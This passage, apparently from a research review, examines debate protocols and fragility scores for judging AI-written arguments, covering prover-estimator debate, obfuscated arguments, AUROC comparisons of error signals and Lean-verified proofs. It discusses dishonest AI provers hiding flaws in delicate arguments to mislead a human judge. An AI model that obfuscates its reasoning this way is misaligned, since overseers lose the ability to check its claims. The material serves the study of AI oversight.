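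An honest prover with an unstable argument would do much worse in the same debate. Suppose every claim needs all 12 of its subclaims. The estimator labels the main claim false and gives each subclaim a 1/12 chance of being false, then 1/144 in the next round and 1/1,728 in the last. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing on average until the human confirms the last claim. Its total is then 1/1,728, about 15% of what an honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee. The protocol's rules allow unstable arguments, but it effectively rejects them by rewarding correct ones little more than false ones.

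Setting the stakes for ρ = 12 would restore the guarantee, but at a much lower level.

| Depth | Claims at the bottom, with 12 per split | Guaranteed reward for a two-thirds majority | Guaranteed reward if all 12 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/16 | 1/144 |
| 2 | 144 | 1/64 | 1/1,728 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1/256 | 1/20,736 |

Such small rewards are a practical problem because the margin η must be even smaller. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, a prover that is right about 90% of questions earns at most 0.9/256 + η on average, so the theorem guarantees that it earns less than a fully honest prover only if η is below 0.1/256, or 1/2,560. The estimator's maximum size in the proof grows with 1/η². Raising ρ from 4 to 12 at the same depth makes the reward 81 times smaller, and therefore makes this maximum size about 6,600 times larger.

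### Usefulness, safety and the objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by saying that the protocol needs it to be useful, but not to be safe. Soundness holds without it, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by presenting an unstable argument. Without stability, however, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer. An honest prover needs only one stable way to split a claim, however many unstable ways exist. The researchers also consider an argument whose steps depend on fuzzy human judgements unreliable if tiny changes could overturn it. They compare the requirement to the common practice of dropping one study at a time from a meta-analysis to see whether its conclusion changes.

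The first part of this defence depends on where the stability comes from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if enough independent evidence supports each human judgement, a majority vote over that evidence can make an unstable argument stable. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If the eight favourable studies all used the same faulty database, the argument would still have a nominal ρ of 4, although a single mistake could overturn it. The vote could then support a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that voting requires independent evidence for safety as well as usefulness.

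In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling correct but delicate arguments apart from obfuscated false ones, and a protocol can be sound by ignoring both. Barnes also objected that the first version's definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

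The revised definition answers this last objection only formally. It allows such a proof, with ρ = q, but the guaranteed reward is then 1/q^(d+1). Checking a random one of the q^d bottom-level claims would find a single flaw with a higher probability, 1/q^d. The protocol therefore offers no advantage over random checking for the arguments Barnes was worried about.

Several other assumptions could fail in practice:

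- **The prover knows the answer to every subclaim.** An AI system might recognise a correct conclusion from experience without being able to justify each step in terms a human can judge.
- **The estimator knows roughly what the prover knows.** Irving wrote in the same discussion that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.
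- **The human is right about the last claim.** One commenter asked what would happen if people systematically rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the method and called it a big issue.
- **Training finds a good estimator.** The proof shows that one exists by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers, which nobody could do in practice. The limit on its size also includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), or about 17 million for 12 subclaims.

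Soundness also holds only on average. It gives the prover a reason to answer correctly on most questions, but does not guarantee that the judge can identify the honest side in any particular debate.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Both began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The debates used multiple-choice questions about long passages of text, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover after every fifth batch to increase its reward.

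Neither model learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and the prover barely changed from the original model. Using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not fix the problem. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims became less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

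Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from noisy rewards, and say the failure is structural and not a result of the models' size. Their experiment cannot establish that, because the prover could not reliably break a claim into relevant parts, so the debates hardly tested how a competent prover responds to the incentives. Guan and Hou also used short debates and planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscation. To provide stability, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. This can reduce the judge's random mistakes, but it does not make the prover's argument less dependent on a single subclaim.

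### Making sensitive arguments lose outright

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Brown-Cohen co-wrote, describes a second protocol that explicitly tests ρ. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater then calculates ρ from those answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately, even if the argument is correct. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues from there. A human judges the last claim.

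The second debater needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which subclaims are true. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the first debater says that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad for the claim to be false, so checking one of them at random would catch a lie about a quarter of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could reverse the conclusion. Then ρ = 50, and the argument loses if the limit on ρ is any lower than that.

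If the first debater's answer is false, each debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and depth d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 293 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing the false answer. If all 12 subclaims are needed at each level, it would take about 8,000 debates. This guarantee applies to every question, while the earlier protocol's guarantee was an average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

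They also prove that no protocol can check delicate arguments with far fewer human judgements than these two need, if it can learn those judgements only by asking for them. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is less than one half, a checker needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d judgements. For 90% reliability at a depth of 3, that is at least 52 judgements when ρ = 4 and 1,383 when ρ = 12. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has unlimited computing power, provided the questions at the bottom are all different.

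*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) includes a similar requirement without a second debater. Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful, so they design protocols in which a single AI system convinces a verifier. One type works if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers, and halving that share roughly doubles the number of checks needed. If two-thirds of a large set of answers support a conclusion, the majority can tolerate errors in almost a sixth of all the answers, so a random check would catch a lie about one time in six. The second debater in Li and colleagues' protocol would catch it one time in four, because it checks only the studies that supposedly support the claim. Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks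 robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though this helps only if the answers do not share the same mistake.

Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using what the debaters know. Barnes had suggested looking for a way to separate arguments in which the debaters would quickly recognise a false step from those in which they would not. A debater who understands the mathematics behind the Miller–Rabin test could quickly tell whether a step in its proof was false, even if the proof needed every step, but no debater could do the same for the 1,000 ranges.

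## Whether fragility predicts error

A hospital that scored several hundred AI-written memos for fragility would want to know whether the fragile ones are wrong more often, and whether the score adds anything to signals that need less computation, such as the AI system's stated confidence. Researchers can test both on questions with known answers. So far, some fragility scores detect errors well on some kinds of question, but a simpler signal often does better on others.

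### Measuring how well a score finds errors

The usual measure of how well fragility predicts error is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more fragile than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and scores that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would give 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score as less fragile than right ones.

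AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so researchers can use it to compare scores with different scales. It does not show what threshold the hospital should use to decide which memos to check and which to trust, or how many correct memos that threshold would flag for checking.

The main baselines are the model's stated confidence and its agreement with itself across several answers to the same question. Neither requires access to the model's internal workings. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested both signals, and their average, for three open models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice.

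| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities | Law only | Philosophy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 | 0.717 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 | 0.717 |
| Average of both, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 | 0.769 |
| Average of both, eight runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.782 |

In each of the three broad fields, combining the signals over two runs did better than using either signal alone over eight. A fragility method that reruns a model dozens of times should therefore have to beat this combination, not just a single statement of confidence.

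Both baselines have weaknesses that a fragility score might make up for. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three extra answers was the weakest signal, with AUROCs of 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet. All three extra answers supported four of the nine DeepSeek errors that the researchers audited, and two of the eight Sonnet errors. A model can repeat a misconception each time it is sampled, but changing the question might lead it to a different answer. Stated confidence was a much better signal, with AUROCs above 0.9, but rewording the request for it moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

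Measuring the length of an answer takes even less computation. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.849, because the model tended to write more on problems it got wrong. Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, reached at most 0.724.

### Changing the question

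A simple fragility score would measure how far a model's preference for its answer moves when one keyword disappears from the question. Tong, Bai and colleagues found in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) that this does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Their questions described a scientist and asked the model to choose between two candidates. Blanking out a detail such as an award or a university moved the model's preference by 0.45 on average (in units of log-probability) when its answer was wrong, and by 0.50 when its answer was right.

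The model's behavior after the deletion was more informative. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The correct musician has links to Warner Bros. Records but not to a group called the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still picks Clapton, perhaps because its training data linked him more strongly to the record label. If so, deleting the label should let the model switch to Stewart. When a model instead answers correctly because of a keyword, deleting that keyword more often leaves the model undecided.

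Tong and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It blanks out an influential keyword, remeasures the effect of each remaining keyword, and passes both sets of measurements to a classifier trained on questions with known answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.910 on questions about scientists where a separate check had shown that the model had learned the relevant facts, but only 0.794 on the full set. Without retraining, the detector reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

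The detector learns from labelled examples and most sampling methods do not, so some of its advantage could come from the labels. The labels are unlikely to explain all of it, because the detector also outperformed SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, by 0.949 to 0.840 on a set of trivia questions. On GSM8K, the detector scored 0.747, below the 0.790 of a method that compares repeated answers. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in multi-step calculations seldom depend on a single keyword. Combining the detector with other signals raised the GSM8K score to 0.821.

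Rewording a whole question appears to help less. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) rephrases each question, groups the resulting answers by meaning, and measures how much they vary. This method achieved an AUROC as high as 0.887, but the paper attributes most of the improvement over earlier methods to better grouping of the answers and only a modest part to the rephrasing.

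### Changing the model's internal state

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, developed the closest counterpart to the fragility index. They count how hard they have to push on a model's internal activity before its answer changes:

1. In the last ten layers of the network, find the word that the model is most ready to say.
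2. Push the activity in those layers towards or away from that word, starting at 1% of the activity's normal size.
3. Increase the push in steps of one percentage point, up to 50%, until the meaning of the answer changes. The smallest push that changes it is the answer's margin.

Correct answers had larger margins on average in all 15 combinations of three models and five question sets, but the margins of correct and incorrect answers still overlapped considerably, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75. Token entropy did better in 11 of the 15 combinations and requires no extra runs, while finding a margin can take up to 100 runs. The margin was more useful in combination with other measures. Adding it to agreement between repeated answers improved the AUROC in every combination. Adding it to token entropy helped in 11, but made predictions worse for all three models on medical exam questions.

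Training models on new facts also gave mixed results. After Komanduri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on facts about certain subjects, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 for answers that changed from wrong to right, and fell slightly for answers that stayed wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, margins also rose for answers that stayed wrong, and they rose almost as much for subjects left out of the training. A larger margin therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the fact.

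*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It measures how uncertain the model is about each token under this noise, then sums the results over the whole answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the best version of this score reached 0.829, compared with 0.764 for the best alternative. On GSM8K, a signal that needs less compute did better. The score also tended to become less reliable as problems got harder.

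Zhang and colleagues add up uncertainty over every token, so longer answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores. Their main comparison doesn't include answer length as a baseline, although length did very well on GSM8K in *The Alignment Tax*. Part of their method's advantage may therefore come from measuring answer length.

### Finding the sentence that went wrong

Small perturbations can help an overseer find the mistake in an argument they already distrust. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) slightly alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and record which later tokens become less probable. They tested this on answers known to contain a mistake. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, the top-scoring 10% of sentences included the first wrong sentence 45% of the time, compared with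 20% for token entropy and 27% for the weight-noise method. On harder science questions with a stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, the figure for the embedding method was 32%.

The method adds about 0.3 seconds to an answer that takes 13 seconds to write. Wen and colleagues also tested whether it could help correct errors. They had GPT-5.6 inspect the flagged sentences and report any errors to Llama, which then revised its answers. Accuracy on precalculus problems rose from 33% to 51%. When they used token entropy to choose the sentences, accuracy reached 44%, and a majority vote over repeated answers gave 43%.

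Wen and colleagues warn that their scores may not be comparable between questions, so the hospital could use them to choose sentences within a memo but not to choose between memos. The method also did worse than sampling at finding false claims in biographies. An invented birthplace may not depend on anything earlier in the text, in which case changing that text would not expose it.

*FACT-E* (2026) edits the reasoning itself, for example by changing an operation, swapping a concept or adding a contradiction. In its case studies, chains of reasoning with errors and wrong answers scored 0.177 and 0.338, while sound ones scored about 0.8. These cases are too few to establish how often the method would rank a wrong argument above a right one.

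The results below all come from Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the best competing method that used only the model's answers and their probabilities.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Questions | AUROC, fragility | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Keywords in the question | Trivia | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Tong and colleagues | Keywords in the question | School mathematics | 0.747 | 0.790 |
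| Komanduri and colleagues | Internal activity | Trivia | 0.743 | 0.834 |
| Komanduri and colleagues | Internal activity | Medical exams | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Competition mathematics | 0.829 | 0.764 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | School mathematics | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Wen and colleagues | Embeddings | Claims in biographies | 0.678 | 0.778 |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different samples and baselines. For example, the best competing method on trivia scored 0.747 in one study and 0.834 in another.

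### Predicting flips instead of errors

Some studies use similar methods to predict which answers will flip after an edit, rather than which are wrong. An answer that flips may have been right before the edit.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tried to predict which of a model's correct solutions would fail when someone reworded the problem or added a contradictory premise. Their predictor estimates a problem's difficulty from the model's internal state and treats hard problems as fragile. On 34 labelled cases from a mathematics competition for AI models, it was right 28 times, against 24 for a predictor based on the problem's length. Its AUROC was 0.88, although with so few cases the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 1.

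On a second set of problems, the AUROC fell to 0.35, so the easier problems tended to be more fragile. Ishraq and colleagues attribute most of this reversal to the mix of edits. One type of edit caused most of the flips in the second set, and the set's creators had applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. A fragility score can therefore rise or fall with difficulty depending on which edits it includes. If models also make more mistakes on hard problems, the same score could predict errors in one set and correct answers in another.

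Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* that a model can be fragile and still correct. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a physics problem about the kinetic energy of a moving object, with four different values for the laboratory's floor area, which is irrelevant. The model answered correctly each time, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of 2.8 from the smallest area to the largest. On half of the study's 140 sets of problems, that probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65, and on some it fell by a factor much larger than 2.8.

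A classifier using the model's internal state predicted these drops with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using token entropy reached 0.727, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. A third classifier, trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, predicted the drops about as well (0.766), which indirectly suggests that sensitivity and error overlap.

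A model's uncertainty about its original answer can also predict whether that answer will flip. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". In 85 of 96 combinations of model and uncertainty measure, answers that flipped had been more uncertain beforehand than answers that didn't. A fragility score adds less information if much of it is already captured by uncertainty.

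### Clinical trials and replications

For human research, the evidence that fragile findings are wrong more often is mostly indirect. Walsh and colleagues did not check whether later trials contradicted the 399 they surveyed, and the magnesium trial LIMIT-2 is a single case. The papers that introduced multiverse analysis and specification curves did not test whether findings with a high survival rate replicate more often.

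Trials with a low index should still fail to replicate more often, even if the index adds no information beyond the p value, because a low index usually accompanies a p value close to 0.05. If a treatment's true effect equals a trial's estimate, an identical repeat will be significant about 50% of the time when the first p value was 0.05, and about 80% of the time when it was 0.005.

A fairer test would compare trials with similar p values but different indices, such as the memo's trial, with an index of 1, and the trial of 8,000 patients, with an index of 9. Researchers would also need to account for trial size. For two equal groups and Fisher's exact test, the number of patients, the total number of events and the p value determine the index, so it might summarise them conveniently but cannot predict anything that a good formula based on them could not.

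A survival rate could add more, because calculating it requires new analyses. But every specification uses the same data, so if the people in a study happened to show an effect that does not exist in general, the finding might survive every specification and still fail in a new sample. The reanalysis of 100 published studies measured agreement between analyses of the same data, so it cannot by itself settle whether survival rates predict replication. Researchers could test this by calculating survival rates for findings that others are about to replicate, then checking whether those rates predict success better than the original p values and sample sizes.

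### A test for long arguments

Most of the AI results concern short answers. Testing fragility on long arguments requires arguments that experts have already checked, ideally with the location of each mistake marked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. A test could proceed as follows:

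1. **Fix the score.** Before looking at the experts' labels, choose one procedure for dividing arguments into premises, one list of allowed changes and one rule for what counts as a flip.
2. **Judge the unedited argument.** Ask an AI system that did not write the argument whether it contains an error, and record the reply as a baseline.
3. **Measure fragility.** Apply the changes, and have the same system judge each time whether the conclusion still follows.
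4. **Measure the cheaper signals.** Record stated confidence, agreement between repeated judgements, token entropy and length. Allow the repeated judgements as much computing time as the fragility score uses.
5. **Compare them on the same arguments.** Calculate the AUROC of the cheaper signals with and without the fragility score, and keep different solutions to one question together when dividing the data for training and testing.
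6. **Check the location.** Record how often the premise that the score marks as most critical is the one the experts found to be wrong.

Step 2 matters because a flawed argument may have no valid support for a premise change to remove. If the judging system detects the mistake directly, the hospital doesn't need a fragility score. The score can help most where direct checking fails, and Recchia and colleagues found that on some of their tasks, experts outperformed even the best models they tested.

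Step 5 follows Mishra and colleagues, who recommend judging any new signal against the one that is easiest to compute among those that could explain its success. This step also requires many arguments. With 135 sets of problems, they measured a difference of 0.033 in AUROC, with an uncertainty of about ±0.11. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to ±0.033 would take about 1,400 sets.

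According to Recchia and colleagues, some of the flawed solutions exist because researchers asked a model to introduce an error, which human experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. A planted error may leave traces in the style of the text that a natural one would not, so the test should report results for the two kinds separately. The datasets have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Repeating the test on newly written arguments would guard against this. The test should also cover several fields and mixes of edits, given the reversal that Ishraq and colleagues found.

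### Policy, philosophy and forecasting

Calculating AUROC requires knowing which arguments were right and which were wrong. Del and colleagues could calculate it for law and philosophy only because they used exam questions with answer keys. Even then, a single statement of confidence predicted correctness in law barely better than chance.

Policy advice can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. If the hospital adopts the drug and heart attacks fall, the memo may still have been wrong, since they might have fallen anyway. The advice may also depend on how it weighs costs against benefits, which other people would reasonably weigh differently. A different weighting could reverse the recommendation without exposing any mistake.

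This difficulty is greater for philosophical questions. In the tree of decisions about whether we should fear death, changing the first choice reversed the answer, but there is no accepted answer key to show which branch is mistaken. Researchers could instead ask philosophers to mark invalid steps, then test whether fragile arguments contain more of them. This would measure bad reasoning, but it wouldn't resolve disputes about the premises.

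Researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but one outcome is weak evidence about the argument behind it. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 70% chance, it will still fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers would need many resolved forecasts to find out whether those based on fragile arguments had larger errors on average. They would also have to account for the time between each forecast and the event, since arguments about distant events might be both more fragile and more likely to be wrong.

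The methods also may not transfer to policy arguments or commercial systems. The keyword detector was strongest on questions where one misleading association could explain the mistake, and weaker on calculations with several steps. Policy arguments are usually even longer, and they mix factual claims with inferences and values. Most of the methods also need access to a model's internal state, which the makers of commercial systems seldom provide, and researchers have tested them mainly on small open models. A hospital using a commercial system could change only the prompt or the written argument.

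## Correct arguments that score as fragile

A fragility score might catch many wrong arguments and still be unfair to some correct ones. The complaint runs as follows:

1. A fragility score measures how small a change would flip an argument's conclusion.
2. Some correct arguments are a small change away from a flip.
3. An overseer who rejects arguments by their score rejects those that are a small change away from a flip.

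Such an overseer will therefore reject some correct arguments. The complaint needs all three premises, so its own premise count is 1.

Premise 1 is true of the premise count and the fragility index, which ignore how likely each change is. It is less true of measures that include probabilities, such as how far the pharmacist's confidence in p could fall before the memo's advice changed. Premise 2 is the hardest to deny, while Premise 3 describes a policy that the hospital could decline to adopt.

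### A ten-step proof and three weak supports

Suppose a proof depends on all ten of its steps, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. A second argument has three supports, any one of which is enough, but each has a 40% chance of being false.

| | Ten-step proof | Three supports |
|---|---|---|
| Premise count | 1 | 3 |
| Single deletions that break the argument | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Chance that the argument fails | At most 1% | 6.4% if the supports are independent, 40% if they are always false together |

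The proof's chance of failing is at most 1%, the sum of its ten uncertainties. The second argument fails when all three supports are false, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time if they are independent, but 40% of the time if the same mistake would make all three false.

An overseer who rejected arguments with a count of 1 would therefore discard the proof and keep an argument at least six times as likely to fail. Measuring the share of deletions that break each argument would not help, because this measure ranks the two arguments in the same order.

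The ranking would be right if the proof were less careful. With an error rate of about 1 in 150 per step, the proof would fail as often as the argument with three independent supports, and at 1 in 20 it would fail 40% of the time. The premise count would be 1 at every error rate.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made it with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose the proof needs only one million of those lines. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the proof would contain 1,000 errors on average. To keep the sum of the uncertainties below 1%, each line would need a chance of error below 1 in 100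 million.

Nobody reached confidence in this proof by estimating the doubt in each line. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, gives four reasons for full confidence:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
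- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The premise count is still 1, since a failure of any of these four claims would undermine the result. But four claims are far easier to test than 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes to go through the whole proof.

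Some of the remaining doubt concerns the checkers. A bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof, could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few such bugs for many years, until powerful AI models produced a short spike of discoveries in 2026. Breitner then created con-leche, a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles and runs it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Because the checkers can substitute for one another, this part of the case is much less fragile than the proof it supports.

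Human readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the two exclusions one at a time. Removing the exclusion of −2, −4 and so on makes the statement false, because ζ(−2) = 0. Removing the exclusion of 1 leaves an equivalent statement, because Lean assigns ζ(1) a nonzero value, about −0.977, so that condition is redundant, like premise s in the hospital memo. A measure that deleted conditions would correctly find that one deletion makes the theorem false, but that is no reason to doubt the theorem.

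A proof with the same count can also be wrong. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts because of one sign error. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run such tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

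### Claims near a threshold and single counterexamples

A true claim can also be close to flipping because the facts are close to a threshold. Suppose the hospital allows at most 100 milligrams of an ingredient a day, and an AI system concludes that a tablet with 99.9 milligrams is acceptable. An extra 0.2 milligrams would reverse the conclusion. If the laboratory's measurements are accurate to 0.01 milligrams, the conclusion is safe because the gap is ten times the possible error. If they are typically off by a milligram, the conclusion is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A score based only on the distance to the threshold would be the same in both cases. Many sound clinical trials are similarly close to the significance threshold, which is why trials of effective treatments often have a low fragility index.

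Mathematics has thresholds with no measurement error. Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ. One of its theorems says that if such a function is zero at a point whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1, that real part is ½. The theorem is certain, but Artificial Wasteland shows that extending the range by a single value, from "greater than 0" to "at least 0", would make it false, because some of these functions are zero at points whose real part is exactly 0.

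A refutation by a single counterexample has the fewest possible premises. For example, ζ(−2) = 0 is enough to refute the claim that every zero of ζ has real part ½. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Showing that some sets of points exceed the conjectured limit is enough to refute it, however many other sets obey it. If the counterexample is wrong, nothing else supports the refutation. But a reader has only the counterexample to check, whereas a general claim supported by a thousand favourable examples could still be false.

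### Detectors that find fallacies in valid arguments

A correct argument can also score as fragile because the score is inaccurate. An AI system would often have to judge whether the conclusion still follows after each change, and some AI systems are quick to reject valid reasoning.

*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) tested fallacy detectors on 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. One detector was DeBERTa, a small language model trained on news comments. The others were two larger Llama models, prompted with either a simple yes-or-no question or detailed instructions.

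| Detector | Valid arguments flagged | Fallacies missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, original training | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| DeBERTa, additional training | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple question | 54.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed instructions | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple question | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, detailed instructions | 18.7% | 1.3% |

The original DeBERTa detector flagged as fallacious an argument that the speaker should go to the gym more often because studies show exercise is good for the heart. Singh blames words such as "studies" and "therefore", which the detector had apparently learned to associate with fallacies. The additional training, on 703 pairs of similarly worded arguments with one valid and one invalid argument in each pair, removed more than half of the false alarms. The retrained detector still tended to mistake a reasonable concern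 about who funded a study for a personal attack.

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text, since Singh chose about 60% of the valid arguments because they contained words that often trigger false alarms. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) found the same tendency in nine models released in 2024 and early 2025, which missed almost no fallacies but flagged many of its 502 sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, objected to the advice that beginners should start with a flat board, calling the rule too general. Models that reasoned before answering tended to raise more false alarms than the best of those that didn't.

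*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that grade answers, finds that these systems lean towards accepting answers more often than towards rejecting them. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But another grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wording of the task may explain part of the difference, since a model asked to look for a fallacy may assume there is one.

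Even a modest rate of false alarms can distort a score based on the smallest change that flips the verdict. Suppose the hospital makes ten harmless edits to a valid argument and uses a detector to check whether each edited version still holds. If the detector wrongly reports a failure 9.3% of the time, independently for each edit, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm, which would make the argument appear to be one change away from failure. At a false-alarm rate of 26.7%, the chance is about 96%. Errors on versions of the same argument would probably overlap, which would lower both chances. A single false alarm would have much less effect on a score based on the share of edits that flip the verdict.

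### Premises that people can judge only roughly

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose debate protocol gives little reward to delicate but correct arguments, argue that it is reasonable to distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. The two examples above support this view. Suppose the ten steps are claims about hospital policy, and the pharmacist cannot tell a 0.1% chance of error in each step from a 5% chance. The argument's chance of failure could then be anywhere from 1% to 40%. If the pharmacist misjudges each of the three independent supports by the same five percentage points, so that each has a 45% chance of being false rather than 40%, the chance that all three are false rises only from 6.4% to 9.1%. A reader who can make only rough judgements therefore has good reason to distrust an argument that needs every step, because it magnifies small errors of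 judgement.

This defence does not apply when people or programs can judge each step precisely, as with a Lean proof. It also does not show that the argument is bad, although it justifies caution about what the reader knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems, every efficient way of dividing up a correct argument is unstable. For those problems, rejecting unstable arguments would exclude the correct answer even when an honest system proposed it.

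### Counting only the likely changes

A score could also weight each change by how likely it is. This ranks the ten-step proof and the three supports correctly, with at most 1% for the proof and at least 6.4% for the supports. It would also treat the two laboratories differently, because an error of 0.1 milligrams is likely in one and almost impossible in the other.

But someone has to supply the probabilities. If the pharmacist could reliably estimate how often each premise fails, and how often they fail together, she could calculate the probability that the argument fails. The hospital could then use that probability and would have little need for a fragility score. If the estimates come from the AI system that wrote the argument, its overconfidence will make the argument look sturdy.

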